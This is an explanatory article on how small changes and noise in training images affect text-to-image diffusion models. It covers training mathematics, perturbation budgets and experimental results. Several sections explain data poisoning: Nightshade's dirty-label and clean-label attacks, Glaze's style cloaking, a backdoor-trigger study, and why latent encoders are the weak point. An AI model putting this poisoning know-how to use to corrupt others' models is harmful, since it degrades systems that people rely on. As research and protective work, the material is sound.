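# How small changes to training images affect what diffusion models learn

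## How does a diffusion model learn from images, and what counts as a small change to them?

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Engineers add random noise to pictures and train the model on them until it can tell the noise from the picture. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. The best-known diffusion models are text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, which turn a typed description, called the prompt, into a picture. Their training data are captioned pictures scraped from the web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at between 500 million and 5 billion for models like Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2.

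Nobody looks through all the pictures a diffusion model trains on. Some have sensor noise or compression damage, some have the wrong caption, and people may have altered a few on purpose to interfere with training. Whether such changes matter when they are too slight to notice depends on how training works and on what "slight" means, which is harder to define than it may seem.

### One step of training

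The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a picture $x_0$ from the training set. Its colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which Ho and colleagues rescale to run from −1 to 1. The training program picks a noise level $t$ at random between 1 and 1000 and draws a sheet of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, one independent random number for each colour value in the picture. Then it mixes the two:

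$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows. With the paper's schedule, the picture is almost unchanged at $t=1$. At $t=500$, the picture has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise 0.96, and by $t=1000$ the picture's weight is below 0.01.

A neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ receives the mixture $x_t$ and the level $t$, and outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. The training loss is the average squared error of that guess:

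$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2\right]$$

The double bars denote the sum of squared differences over all colour values, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over random levels, pictures and noise. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ slightly to lower the error, and the program moves on to other pictures. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise at $t=1000$, subtracts a scaled version of the network's prediction, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats down to $t=1$.

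Guessing noise teaches a network what dogs look like because the best guess depends on which pictures are likely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give the relation as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t) \approx -\sigma_t \nabla \log p(x_t)$, where $\sigma_t$ is the strength of the noise and $p$ is the probability density of noised training images. The gradient $\nabla \log p$, called the score, points from a noisy image towards more probable ones. Altering the training images changes $p$, and therefore changes the score that the network is trained to match.

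The training recipe gives relatively little weight to fine detail. The full statistical derivation gives each noise level its own weight in the loss, but Ho and colleagues dropped those weights because the samples came out better, which reduced the influence of the levels where the noise is faint. By the sixteenth of the thousand levels on their schedule, the typical noise on a pixel exceeds eight of its 255 steps of brightness, so a subtle alteration is weaker than the noise for nearly all of training. The noise doesn't erase the alteration, because the program draws new noise each time it uses the picture, while the alteration stays the same.

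### The compressed code, the caption and guidance

Training on raw pixels is expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a compressed space, and by 2023 almost all leading image models worked this way, as Shan and colleagues report. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$, the latent code, and a decoder turns such a code back into an image. With a downsampling factor of 8, one of several that Rombach and colleagues tried, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a 64 × 64 grid. They train the encoder and decoder first, and then run diffusion training as before with codes in place of pictures:

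$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $y$ is the caption, and $\tau_\theta$ is a text encoder that turns the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word.

Rombach and colleagues designed the encoder to discard detail that people cannot perceive, but it is not guaranteed to discard every imperceptible alteration. The denoising network receives only the code, never the pixels, so a faint pixel pattern that changes the code a lot has the same effect on training as replacing the picture with a different one. *Glaze* (2023) describes a free tool for artists that searches for such patterns, so that a model trained on the altered artworks learns a different style from the artist's own.

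The caption enters the network through cross-attention. At several layers, each position in the latent grid produces a query vector, and each word of the caption produces a key vector and a value vector. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^\top$ scores how relevant each word is to each position, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each position then receives the weighted sum of the values. Learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values, and the same noise-prediction loss trains them. What the denoising network links to a concept such as "dog" or "cubism" therefore comes from the pictures that arrived with that word, or a related one, in the caption.

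Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Dataset builders also use CLIP to discard badly matched captions, and researchers use it to judge generated images, although it is an imperfect measure.

One more device acts only at sampling time. During training the program occasionally replaces the caption with an empty one, $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to predict noise with a prompt and without. Ho and Salimans combine the two predictions when generating. In the notation of Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, the combination is

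$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

with $s$ as the guidance scale. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect and at $s=1$ it has its ordinary effect. Above 1 the process steers away from what the model would have drawn unprompted, which, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, brings the output closer to the prompt and makes it less varied.

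Guidance can amplify the effect of altered training images. Suppose training on them has shifted the network's prediction by $\delta$ when the prompt mentions a dog, but left the unprompted prediction unchanged. The guided prediction then shifts by $s\delta$. If both predictions had shifted by $\delta$, the guided one would shift by only $\delta$. This holds for a single step, and the finished image need not change in the same proportion. Guidance also affects quality scores. The most common, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. The same model has a different FID at each guidance scale, so Chen and colleagues compared their models at scales from 1.5 to 10.

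### Where altered images can enter

Training from scratch starts with random weights and is expensive. Shan and colleagues put the first version of Stable Diffusion at 150,000 hours of GPU time, or $600,000. Academic experiments are smaller. Shan and colleagues trained latent diffusion models on one million image-caption pairs, each of which took eight days on one GPU. Chen and colleagues trained over 50 models on two public datasets, ImageNet-1K and CC3M.

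Continued training means training a finished model further on a new and much smaller batch. Developers do this routinely; Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were each trained from an earlier version. Shan and colleagues gave 100,000 new pairs to models that had already trained on roughly 600 million or more. The proportion of altered images therefore depends on which total is used. A hundred altered images would be one in a thousand of the new batch, but about one in six million of everything the model had trained on.

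Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a single subject or style with a handful of images. For *Glaze*, four working artists each supplied 26 to 34 pieces, and the experimenters fine-tuned on 80% of them, or about 21 to 27 per artist. With so few training images, all of them may be altered, and tools like Glaze depend on most of them being altered. A strong effect in fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about what happens with a web-scale training set, where only a tiny share of the images is altered.

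Editing a protected photo with a finished model differs from training because the model's weights stay fixed and it learns nothing from the altered image. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) examine this case in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, and *PREEMPT* (2026) also examines it.

### Putting a number on "small"

Researchers who alter images by computer set themselves a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. The simplest kind is a limit per pixel. A limit of 8/255 means that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, so that a mid-grey value of 128 has to stay between 120 and 136. (On the −1 to 1 scale used in training, the same limit is 16/255, or about 0.063.)

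How visible a change within this limit is depends on its pattern. Adding the same amount to every pixel makes the picture a shade brighter, which hardly anyone would notice without the original alongside. Random speckle over gravel or leaves would probably disappear, but a regular ripple across a clear blue sky could be quite easy to see. The limit caps the change at each pixel but doesn't account for how the changes are arranged, which is much of what people see. It also rules out some changes that people wouldn't notice. Shifting a photo sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but breaks the limit along every sharp edge. Other pixel-by-pixel measures have similar trouble. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, give the example of blur, which changes a picture a great deal to the eye but very little in Euclidean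 pixel distance.

Their alternative is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It passes both images through a neural network that other researchers trained for a different task, such as recognising objects, and compares the activations inside:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat y'^{\,l}_{hw}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

The index $l$ runs over layers of the network, and $h,w$ over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions within a layer. The vectors $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the activations for the two images at one position, rescaled to unit length. The vector $w_l$ holds a weight for each channel, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch and two distorted copies, asked which copy was closer to the original, and fitted the weights to the answers.

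Shan and colleagues allow an LPIPS distance of 0.07 on images of 512 × 512 pixels. The number has no unit and is not a percentage, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what other values look like. *Glaze* showed 1,156 artists pairs of original and altered artworks and asked whether they would post the altered one on their own website. More than 92% were willing at a budget of 0.05, and 32.8% were still willing at 0.2, which the paper calls "clearly visible to human eye". A budget of 0.07 is near the faint end of that range, where one would expect a light texture that shows up on close inspection or in flat areas of colour. But the survey measured which changes artists would accept to protect their work, and these can include changes they easily see.

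The formula also does not rule out a visible change. It averages over positions, so an image with a strong mark in one corner can still have a low total. Its agreement with human judgment is only moderate. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, where guessing would score 50%, people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Network distances of this type, before any fitting to human answers, matched people's judgments 67 to 69% of the time, and plain pixel distance matched them 63.2% of the time. Both *Glaze* and Shan and colleagues enforce the budget through a penalty for exceeding it, which discourages larger changes but does not forbid them.

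### Two meanings of "benign"

People call small image changes benign in two senses, and much of the confusion on this subject comes from mixing them. One sense covers accidental noise that nobody designed to have an effect, such as sensor grain, compression artefacts, blur, or a caption attached to the wrong picture. Chen and colleagues study errors of this type by deliberately swapping captions at random to imitate accidental mismatches.

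The other sense covers a designed perturbation that merely looks harmless. Somebody has run an optimisation to find it, and out of all the patterns that fit the budget has picked one for its effect on a model. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, note that an observer might well dismiss such a pattern as an innocuous imaging artefact, though their own experiments found that it can sway human perception as well. (Shan and colleagues add a further use of the word, calling ordinary unaltered training images "benign".)

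Two changes to training images can be equally small and equally hard to see, yet have quite different effects on training. Confusing the different senses of "small" therefore leads to bad inferences. Poisoning could still work even if random caption errors do little harm, and the fact that a hundred poisoned images can corrupt a concept is no reason to worry about a badly compressed photo.

A poisoned image is one that somebody has deliberately altered or miscaptioned to change the trained model. In dirty-label poisoning, the caption and picture visibly disagree. To attack "dog", an attacker picks an unrelated concept such as "cat", then pairs captions that mention dogs but not cats with pictures of cats without dogs. Visitors to a web page with such an image would rarely notice, since the caption is usually in the alt text, which browsers show only when an image fails to load. Anyone who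 inspects the dataset, or an automatic filter that compares pictures with text, can spot the mismatch.

In clean-label poisoning, the picture still shows a dog and the caption still says so, but the attacker has added a designed perturbation that shifts the picture's features towards those of a cat. Nightshade, the attack that Shan and colleagues built, is of this type. Only clean-label poisoning involves images altered too slightly to notice, because dirty-label poisoning needs no change to the pixels. Shan and colleagues ran a dirty-label attack first, as a simple baseline for the subtler one.

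## What does the mathematics predict when a small part of the training set changes?

An ideal learner is a network that reaches the lowest possible training loss. No real network does, but the ideal learner has an exact formula, which makes it a useful baseline. If altered images change a real model more than they would change the ideal learner, the excess must come from the real model's design and training.

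### The shift in the score

Suppose the clean pictures have density $p$, and somebody replaces a fraction $e$ of them with pictures from another distribution, $q$. The training program adds noise to each picture separately, so at noise level $t$ the noised pictures have density $(1-e)p_t + e\,q_t$, where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the densities of the noised clean and noised altered pictures. The ideal learner's score is the gradient of the logarithm of this mixture. Using $\nabla p_t = p_t \nabla\log p_t$, it works out as

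$$(1-w)\,\nabla\log p_t + w\,\nabla\log q_t, \qquad w = \frac{e\,q_t}{(1-e)\,p_t + e\,q_t}$$

By Bayes' rule, $w$ is the probability that a given noisy picture started out as one of the altered ones. The score has therefore changed by exactly $w(\nabla\log q_t - \nabla\log p_t)$. When $e\,q_t/p_t$ is small, $w$ is close to $e\,q_t/p_t$, and the change is approximately

$$\Delta_t \approx e\,\frac{q_t}{p_t}\left(\nabla\log q_t - \nabla\log p_t\right)$$

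Scarvelis and Solomon (2025) prove in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* that this is the derivative of the ideal score with respect to $e$ at $e=0$.

The factor $e$ makes the change proportional to the share of altered images. The ratio $q_t/p_t$ makes the change large only at noisy images that altered images are much more likely to produce than clean ones, where clean data are scarce. This ratio averages exactly 1 over the noised clean images, so they rarely reach places where it is huge. The bracket is the difference between the two scores. If the altered and clean images pull a noisy image in the same direction and equally hard, nothing changes there, however many altered images there are.

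### Two clusters on a line

Take one-dimensional "pictures", each a single number. Half of them cluster around −5 and half around 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Now replace 1% of the data with a third cluster of the same width around 8, so that the extra mass sits near the right-hand cluster. The table gives the change in the score with almost no noise, and also with heavy noise of standard deviation 5. (For simplicity, the noise is added without shrinking the data.)

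| Position | $q_t/p_t$, almost no noise | First-order change | Exact change | Exact change, heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.0024 |
| 6.5 | 2 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 180 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.0030 |

With almost no noise, the change to the training set has no effect at the left-hand cluster and hardly any at the centre of the right-hand cluster. At 8, where there was almost no clean data, the effect is thousands of times larger than at 5. Heavy noise spreads the effect out, so it is weak everywhere.

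The row for 8 also shows how the approximation fails. Before the change, the score there was −3, a pull back towards the cluster at 5. The exact new score is about −1.1, a weaker pull in the same direction, but the first-order formula gives +2.4, which would push samples outwards. The true change cannot exceed the difference between the two scores, here 3, because $w$ cannot exceed 1. The approximation has no such limit, and it becomes inaccurate once $e\,q_t/p_t$ is no longer small, even if $e$ itself is tiny.

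The score can change a lot at one place while few outputs change. The ideal learner reproduces its training distribution, so only 1% of its samples come from the new cluster. Few samples get near 8 because where a sample ends up is largely determined while the noise is heavy, and the new cluster barely changes the score at that stage.

### With captions, the share that counts is the concept's own

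A captioned model learns a separate score for each caption. For an ideal learner, the best prediction under the caption "dog" depends only on the training pictures with that caption. The same derivation applies, with $p$ and $q$ restricted to those pictures and $e$ as the poisoned share of them.

Suppose a training set has a million pictures, 1,000 of them have dog captions, and 100 of those 1,000 are poisoned. The poisoned pictures are 0.01% of the whole set, but $e$ for the prompt "dog" is 10%. If the poisoned pictures show cats, the ideal learner generates a cat one time in ten for that prompt, and its output for every other caption is unchanged. Since any one concept appears in only a tiny share of a large training set, the poisoned share of a concept's pictures can easily be orders of magnitude larger than the poisoned share of the whole set.

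Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, prove the exact version of this for wrong class labels. In their two-dimensional toy example, a fifth of the data under one label came from the wrong class. At high levels of diffusion noise, the wrong class had a weight of about 0.2 almost everywhere. As the noise decreased, the weight went to nearly 0 or nearly 1, depending on which class the noisy point was closer to. An ideal learner therefore draws either a dog or a cat, not something halfway between them.

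Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, fit this account. When they gave 40% of the pictures a random wrong label, the FID over all generated images rose only from 1.92 to 2.07, while the average of the ten per-class FIDs rose from 10.23 to 30.45. Shuffling labels doesn't change the pictures themselves, so an ideal learner would also do badly class by class and well overall.

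Real networks can exceed the proportional prediction, however. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, trained Stable Diffusion on pictures from ten classes. They stamped a visible mark on 10% of the training pictures, none of which showed garbage trucks, and captioned them as garbage trucks. If the classes were about equal in size, roughly half the pictures with that caption carried the mark. An ideal learner would then put the mark on about half its outputs for the garbage-truck prompt, but the trained model put it on 73.4%.

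That figure includes the 54% of outputs in which the mark appeared on something other than a garbage truck, which is close to the proportional prediction. The other 19.4% were proper garbage trucks with the mark on them. No garbage truck in the training data had the mark, so an ideal learner would never have drawn a marked one. The network combined two features that appeared only separately in its training data, as people usually want an image model to do. Pan and colleagues also sampled with a guidance weight of 5, which pulls outputs away from the training proportions, so the overshoot isn't all due to what the network learned.

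### What an ideal learner does with faintly altered dogs

Suppose the poisoned pictures still show dogs, with changes too faint to notice. An ideal learner that works directly on pixels generates pictures from the mixture it was given. Everything in that mixture looks like a dog, so the learner generates dogs. This conclusion doesn't depend on the first-order approximation, and it holds for any number of poisoned pictures, including all of them.

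The ideal learner would still learn the alteration, though. Changing each of the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 picture by 8 brightness steps moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 7,100 steps. Noise with a standard deviation of 100 steps per value would hide this pattern from a human viewer, but it typically moves the picture only about 100 steps along the direction of the pattern. A learner that knows the pattern can therefore easily detect it, and would reproduce it on the right share of the dogs it generates, where people would again overlook it.

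These large distances also weaken a general guarantee. Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, bound how far two noised distributions can differ when the original data differ slightly. They measure the original difference by the Wasserstein-2 distance, $W_2$, which is the root-mean-square distance over which one has to move the data to turn one distribution into the other. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ relative to the picture, the bound is

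$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{W_2^2}{\sigma^2} \le \frac{e\,d^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. The second inequality is for a share $e$ of pictures that each move by a distance $d$. Halving the alteration cuts the bound to a quarter, and the bound is loosest when there is little noise. Luo and colleagues also prove that a model trained on the original data cannot in general avoid a cost of this form when the data shift. With $d$ at 7,100 steps and $e$ at 10%, however, the bound is still about 5 when the noise is 1,000 steps, nearly four times the whole brightness range. That is too loose to be of any use. The reassurance about dogs comes from knowing what the altered pictures look like, and the mathematical distance offers very little.

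If imperceptible changes turn dogs into cats, the model must have something that the ideal pixel-space learner lacks. The encoder in latent diffusion is an obvious candidate. In latent diffusion, $p$ and $q$ are distributions of codes, so an ideal learner would treat a slightly altered dog as a miscaptioned cat if its code lay among those of cats. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, found that designed perturbations could move the code about ten times as far as the pixels, after normalising the two scales, and that attacking the denoiser directly was much less effective. *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) reports that diffusion models without an encoder are much harder to mislead. These attacks targeted models that were already trained, so they identify the weak component but do not measure the effect of training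 on the altered images.

Even if an attack badly fools the encoder, the predicted share of corrupted outputs only matches the share of corrupted training images. If 10% of the dog pictures have cat codes, the ideal learner draws a cat 10% of the time when asked for a dog. To corrupt most outputs by altering less than 10% of the pictures, an attack also needs a network that generalises imperfectly, or a sampling method such as guidance that exaggerates what the network has learned.

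### Predicting the change in a picture

A change in the score acts at every step of generation, and its effects can build up or cancel. Scarvelis and Solomon therefore extend the formula from scores to finished pictures. Let $z_s$ be the picture at stage $s$ of a deterministic sampler, and $v_s$ the velocity at which the sampler moves it, which depends on the score. If $\psi_s$ is the displacement of the picture per unit of $e$, then

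$$\frac{d\psi_s}{ds} = \frac{\partial v_s}{\partial e}(z_s) + J_s(z_s)\,\psi_s, \qquad \psi_0 = 0$$

The first term is the push that the altered data add at this stage, given by the score formula. The second term carries earlier displacements forward, and the matrix $J_s$, the derivative of the velocity with respect to the picture, can stretch or shrink them. Multiplying the final $\psi$ by $e$ gives the predicted change.

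The calculation needs no access to the network's weights, its original training data or its training procedure. The trained network already estimates the score $\nabla\log p_t$, and one can recover the density $p_t$ from the score by adding up how much the velocity field spreads or compresses along the sampling path. Computing $q_t$ requires only the added pictures, since each becomes a Gaussian once noised. The whole calculation takes roughly as much compute as generating a picture and computing its likelihood. Older methods, known as influence functions, estimate how the weights would change. They require a compute-intensive matrix inversion and assume convexity, which does not hold for neural networks.

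Scarvelis and Solomon first tested the method on two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, where every score is known exactly, and added the extra mass on top of one cluster. The median error shrank faster than $e$, as it should for a first-order approximation, until numerical error dominated at very small values of $e$.

In this example, moving 1% of the total mass onto the right-hand cluster changes the split from 50–50 to 49.5–50.5. With a deterministic sampler, about one starting noise in 200 now leads to the other cluster, and nearly all the rest barely move. No linear formula can predict those jumps, and a median over 1,000 samples won't show them. They are the most important cases for poisoning, because a dog that becomes a cat has jumped from one cluster to another.

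They then compared the predictions with retrained networks. For faces, they trained the base model on 10,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA, and the second on a mixture that gave a weight of 10% to 495 pictures that CLIP had scored highly for "a photo of an old man". Starting both models from the same noise, they correlated the predicted change in each picture with the actual change. They did the same with handwritten digits from MNIST, adding digits in printed typefaces. The baseline was a simpler prediction that each generated picture moves towards nearby pictures in the new data.

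| Median correlation with the actual change | Formula | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, retrained | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Digits, retrained | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Faces, fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Digits, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The formula clearly has some predictive power, but a correlation of 0.46 means it explains only about a fifth of the variance after retraining. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted change has the right size. The added pictures differed visibly from the old ones and carried a weight of 10%, so the test doesn't closely match the case of a few imperceptibly altered images.

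Scarvelis and Solomon clamped the ratio $q_t/p_t$ between 0.1 and 10 to keep the calculation stable. In the example on the line, the clamp would cut the ratio at 8 from 180 to 10, giving a change of 0.3 instead of the exact 1.9. At the left-hand cluster, it would raise a ratio of practically zero to 0.1, showing an influence where there is almost none. The clamp causes the largest errors where clean data are scarce, which is also where the theory predicts the largest effects.

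The size of a disturbance along the sampling path is a poor guide to its effect on the output. In *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed two series of disturbances with the same total size by the paper's measure. The disturbances in one series reinforced each other and shifted the outputs, while those in the other cancelled out. In pretrained models, a first-order calculation could identify the stages at which a disturbance mattered most, but its predictions of the effect's size were sometimes far off.

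### Where trained networks depart from the ideal

For a finite training set, the model that exactly minimizes the loss copies training images. A useful network has to stop short of this minimum and fill in the gaps between those images, but the loss does not determine exactly how.

Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, split CelebA into two sets of 100,000 faces with no picture in common and trained one denoising network on each. They then gave both networks the same noisy faces and compared the directions in which the networks moved them, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The networks agreed closely at a noise level of 1.0, but the similarity was only 0.55 at 0.001, where the pictures are almost clean. With training sets of 1,000 faces or fewer, the similarity fell towards zero at low noise.

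The networks were also poor at removing faint noise. At a noise level of 0.05, they brought a face only slightly closer to the clean original, and at lower levels they moved it further away. Pavlova and Wei point out that 0.05 is larger than a typical adversarial perturbation, so changes too small to notice fall in the range where the learned score is least reliable.

The true score for real faces is unknown, so these comparisons measure how much networks disagree with each other, not how far they are from the true score. To measure that distance, Pavlova and Wei used two-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians, whose scores are known. Networks trained on 100,000 points did well on round, well-separated clusters. With long, thin clusters, the network trained to reconstruct clean data was inaccurate in the sparse tails, while two networks trained explicitly to match the score did better. When the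 clusters formed a spiral, all three cut straight across towards the centre instead of following the curve. Networks that miss the shape of a two-dimensional spiral are unlikely to get the fine structure of photographs right.

The first-order formula is hardest to test where it predicts the largest change. A handful of altered pictures would change the score mainly close to the data, where two networks trained on entirely clean pictures already disagree. Some of that disagreement probably comes from the random start of training and would appear even if both networks saw the same faces.

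But the two networks produced faces that looked alike at every noise level, so their disagreement over fine detail did not change what the pictures showed. Unreliable scores near the data are not enough to make a model draw a cat when asked for a dog. Pavlova and Wei studied only faces, and only in pixel space, and they leave open whether networks trained on an encoder's codes behave the same way.

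## Does accidental noise in images or captions harm the model?

An ideal learner reproduces its training images along with their flaws, so accidental noise always has some effect. Noise too faint to notice usually causes a faint flaw in some of the outputs. Surprisingly, one large study found that a small number of wrong captions made models better.

### Grainy images

Suppose every training image has random grain of its own, in the form of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. Take a single colour value, and suppose that across the clean images it follows a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$. Variances of independent quantities add, so across the grainy images its variance is $v+s^2$. With diffusion noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on top (again without shrinking the picture), the ideal score changes like this:

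$$-\frac{x}{v+\sigma^2}\quad\longrightarrow\quad-\frac{x}{v+s^2+\sigma^2}$$

A model with the second score generates values with variance $v+s^2$, so its images are grainy. If only a share $e$ of the training images has grain, the same share of an ideal learner's outputs has grain at full strength, and the rest have none.

Grain within the usual budgets for image changes is very weak. Uniform random noise within a limit of 8/255 has a standard deviation of about 0.036 when pixels are scaled from −1 to 1 (the limit on that scale, 16/255, divided by $\sqrt 3$). The diffusion noise in the schedule of Ho and colleagues is stronger than this by the eighth of the thousand levels. From level 107 upwards, the grain adds less than 1% to the variance of the diffusion noise. It mainly affects the lowest noise levels, where the network learns the finest detail.

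Whether anyone would see the grain depends on $v$. If a colour value varies across images with a standard deviation of 0.5, the grain would raise that to 0.501. In a clear sky, where a pixel may typically differ from its surroundings by only 0.01, the grain would raise that difference to nearly 0.04. One would therefore expect to notice the grain first in smooth areas.

This arithmetic applies to models that work directly on pixels. In latent diffusion, an encoder processes the image first and can weaken the grain or pass it on in another form.

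### Why a noisy image is still good training data

A diffusion model can still learn from a grainy image if training treats it as a clean image with some noise already added. Training at noise level $\sigma$ uses a clean image plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the image already contains noise of variance $s^2$, the program can add just the missing $\sigma^2-s^2$, and the result has exactly the same distribution as a clean image with the full amount of noise. This works at every level above $s$, but below $s$ the image is already too noisy and the program has to rely on cleaner ones.

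The training target also needs a correction, since the network would otherwise learn to restore the grainy image. Let $x_0$ be the clean image, $x_s$ the grainy one and $x_t$ the version with all the noise. The total noise is $x_t-x_0$, and on average a fraction $s^2/\sigma^2$ of it was there from the start. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[x_s\mid x_t] = \left(1-\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t] + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\,x_t$$

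The network can learn the left-hand side from grainy images alone. Solving for $\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]$ then gives the best guess at the clean image, even if the network has never seen one.

The correction requires knowing which images are noisy and how noisy they are. It also requires Gaussian noise. Li, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Diffusion*, study noising processes that adapt to the quality of each sample, and prove that these can cancel the effect of Gaussian noise completely, but only above the sample's own noise level. With any other kind of noise, some mismatch remains. (Their experiments use tables and time series instead of images.)

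### What a noisy image is worth

Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024), in *How Much Is a Noisy Image Worth?*, tested the correction by training more than 80 models from scratch on CIFAR-10, 30,000 celebrity faces from CelebA-HQ, and about 1.3 million images from ImageNet. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 to some or all of the images. Even the weakest noise is somewhat stronger than random noise within 8/255, and the strongest is a coarse grain of about 25 brightness steps.

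The network trained on clean images at all noise levels and on noisy images only at levels above their own. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, an image with noise of 0.2 would be usable from level 59 upwards, which is about 94% of the levels. The table gives the resulting FID.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 1.99 | 2.40 | 1.41 |
| 10% clean, 90% with noise of 0.05 | 2.17 | 2.50 | 1.51 |
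| 10% clean, 90% with noise of 0.2 | 2.81 | 2.75 | 1.68 |
| The 10% clean images alone | 17.30 | 11.92 | 10.57 |
| All with noise of 0.2 | 11.93 | 12.97 | 5.32 |

Replacing nine tenths of the images with noisy ones made the results only slightly worse, while discarding those nine tenths made them much worse. Training on noisy images alone also gave poor results, even with the compute-intensive extra training step that Daras and colleagues used for the last row. Including a few clean images helped considerably. On CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.2, a set with only 1% clean images reached an FID of 3.53.

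This is likely because noise hides texture before it hides structure. A grainy photo still shows where the dog is and how many legs it has. The network can learn this structure from the noisy images and needs the clean ones only for fine detail. FID is also more sensitive to structure than to texture, as Daras and colleagues point out, so it may understate what the model loses by learning texture from few examples.

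Their theory also implies that noisy data are much less of a handicap for learning coarse structure than for learning fine detail. It considers data in $k$ clusters, where the standard deviation around the cluster centres is 1 for clean samples and $\sigma$ for noisy ones. A noisy sample counts as $1/\sigma^4$ of a clean one for finding the few dimensions in which the clusters differ, but only $1/\sigma^{4k-2}$ for locating the clusters precisely within those dimensions. With three clusters and $\sigma = 2$, these values are 1/16 and 1/1024.

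They also worked out an exchange rate, by comparing mixed datasets with smaller clean ones. On ImageNet, a set of 10% clean images and 90% with noise of 0.05 had an FID of 1.51. A model trained on 90% of the clean images and nothing else did very slightly better, at 1.50. If a noisy image is worth $c$ clean ones, then

$$0.1+0.9c \le 0.9,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c\le \tfrac{8}{9}$$

and it takes at least 1.125 noisy images to replace a clean one. Similar comparisons give these ranges:

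| Standard deviation of the noise | CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.17 to 1.25 | 1.125 to 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 to 1.5 | 1.125 to 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 to 1.75 | 1.5 to 1.75 |

The ranges are less precise than they look. The FIDs of 1.51 and 1.50 are each uncertain by about 0.02, so the order of the two models could easily be reversed. The rates also apply only to training sets with at least 10% clean images. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a faintly noisy image provides most of the benefit of a clean one if the training accounts for the noise.

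None of the models in these experiments trained on noisy images as though they were clean, so the results don't show what happens when training ignores the noise, as it usually does with pictures from the web. That comparison is available for blur.

### Blur, compression and other real flaws

Flaws in real images are rarely simple Gaussian noise. A model trained in the standard way on blurred images learns the distribution of blurred images, as *Score Distillation Beyond Acceleration* (2025) notes for corruption that adds no noise. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025) measured the harm by blurring 90% of the images in CIFAR-10, which are only 32 × 32 pixels. They trained one set of models on all the images as if they were clean, and another set with a corrected method. The second column of the table, calculated from the formula for Gaussian blur, gives the weight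 that each pixel's original value keeps after blurring.

| Blur width in pixels | Weight of the original value | FID, plain training | FID, corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 85% | 2.47 | 2.44 |
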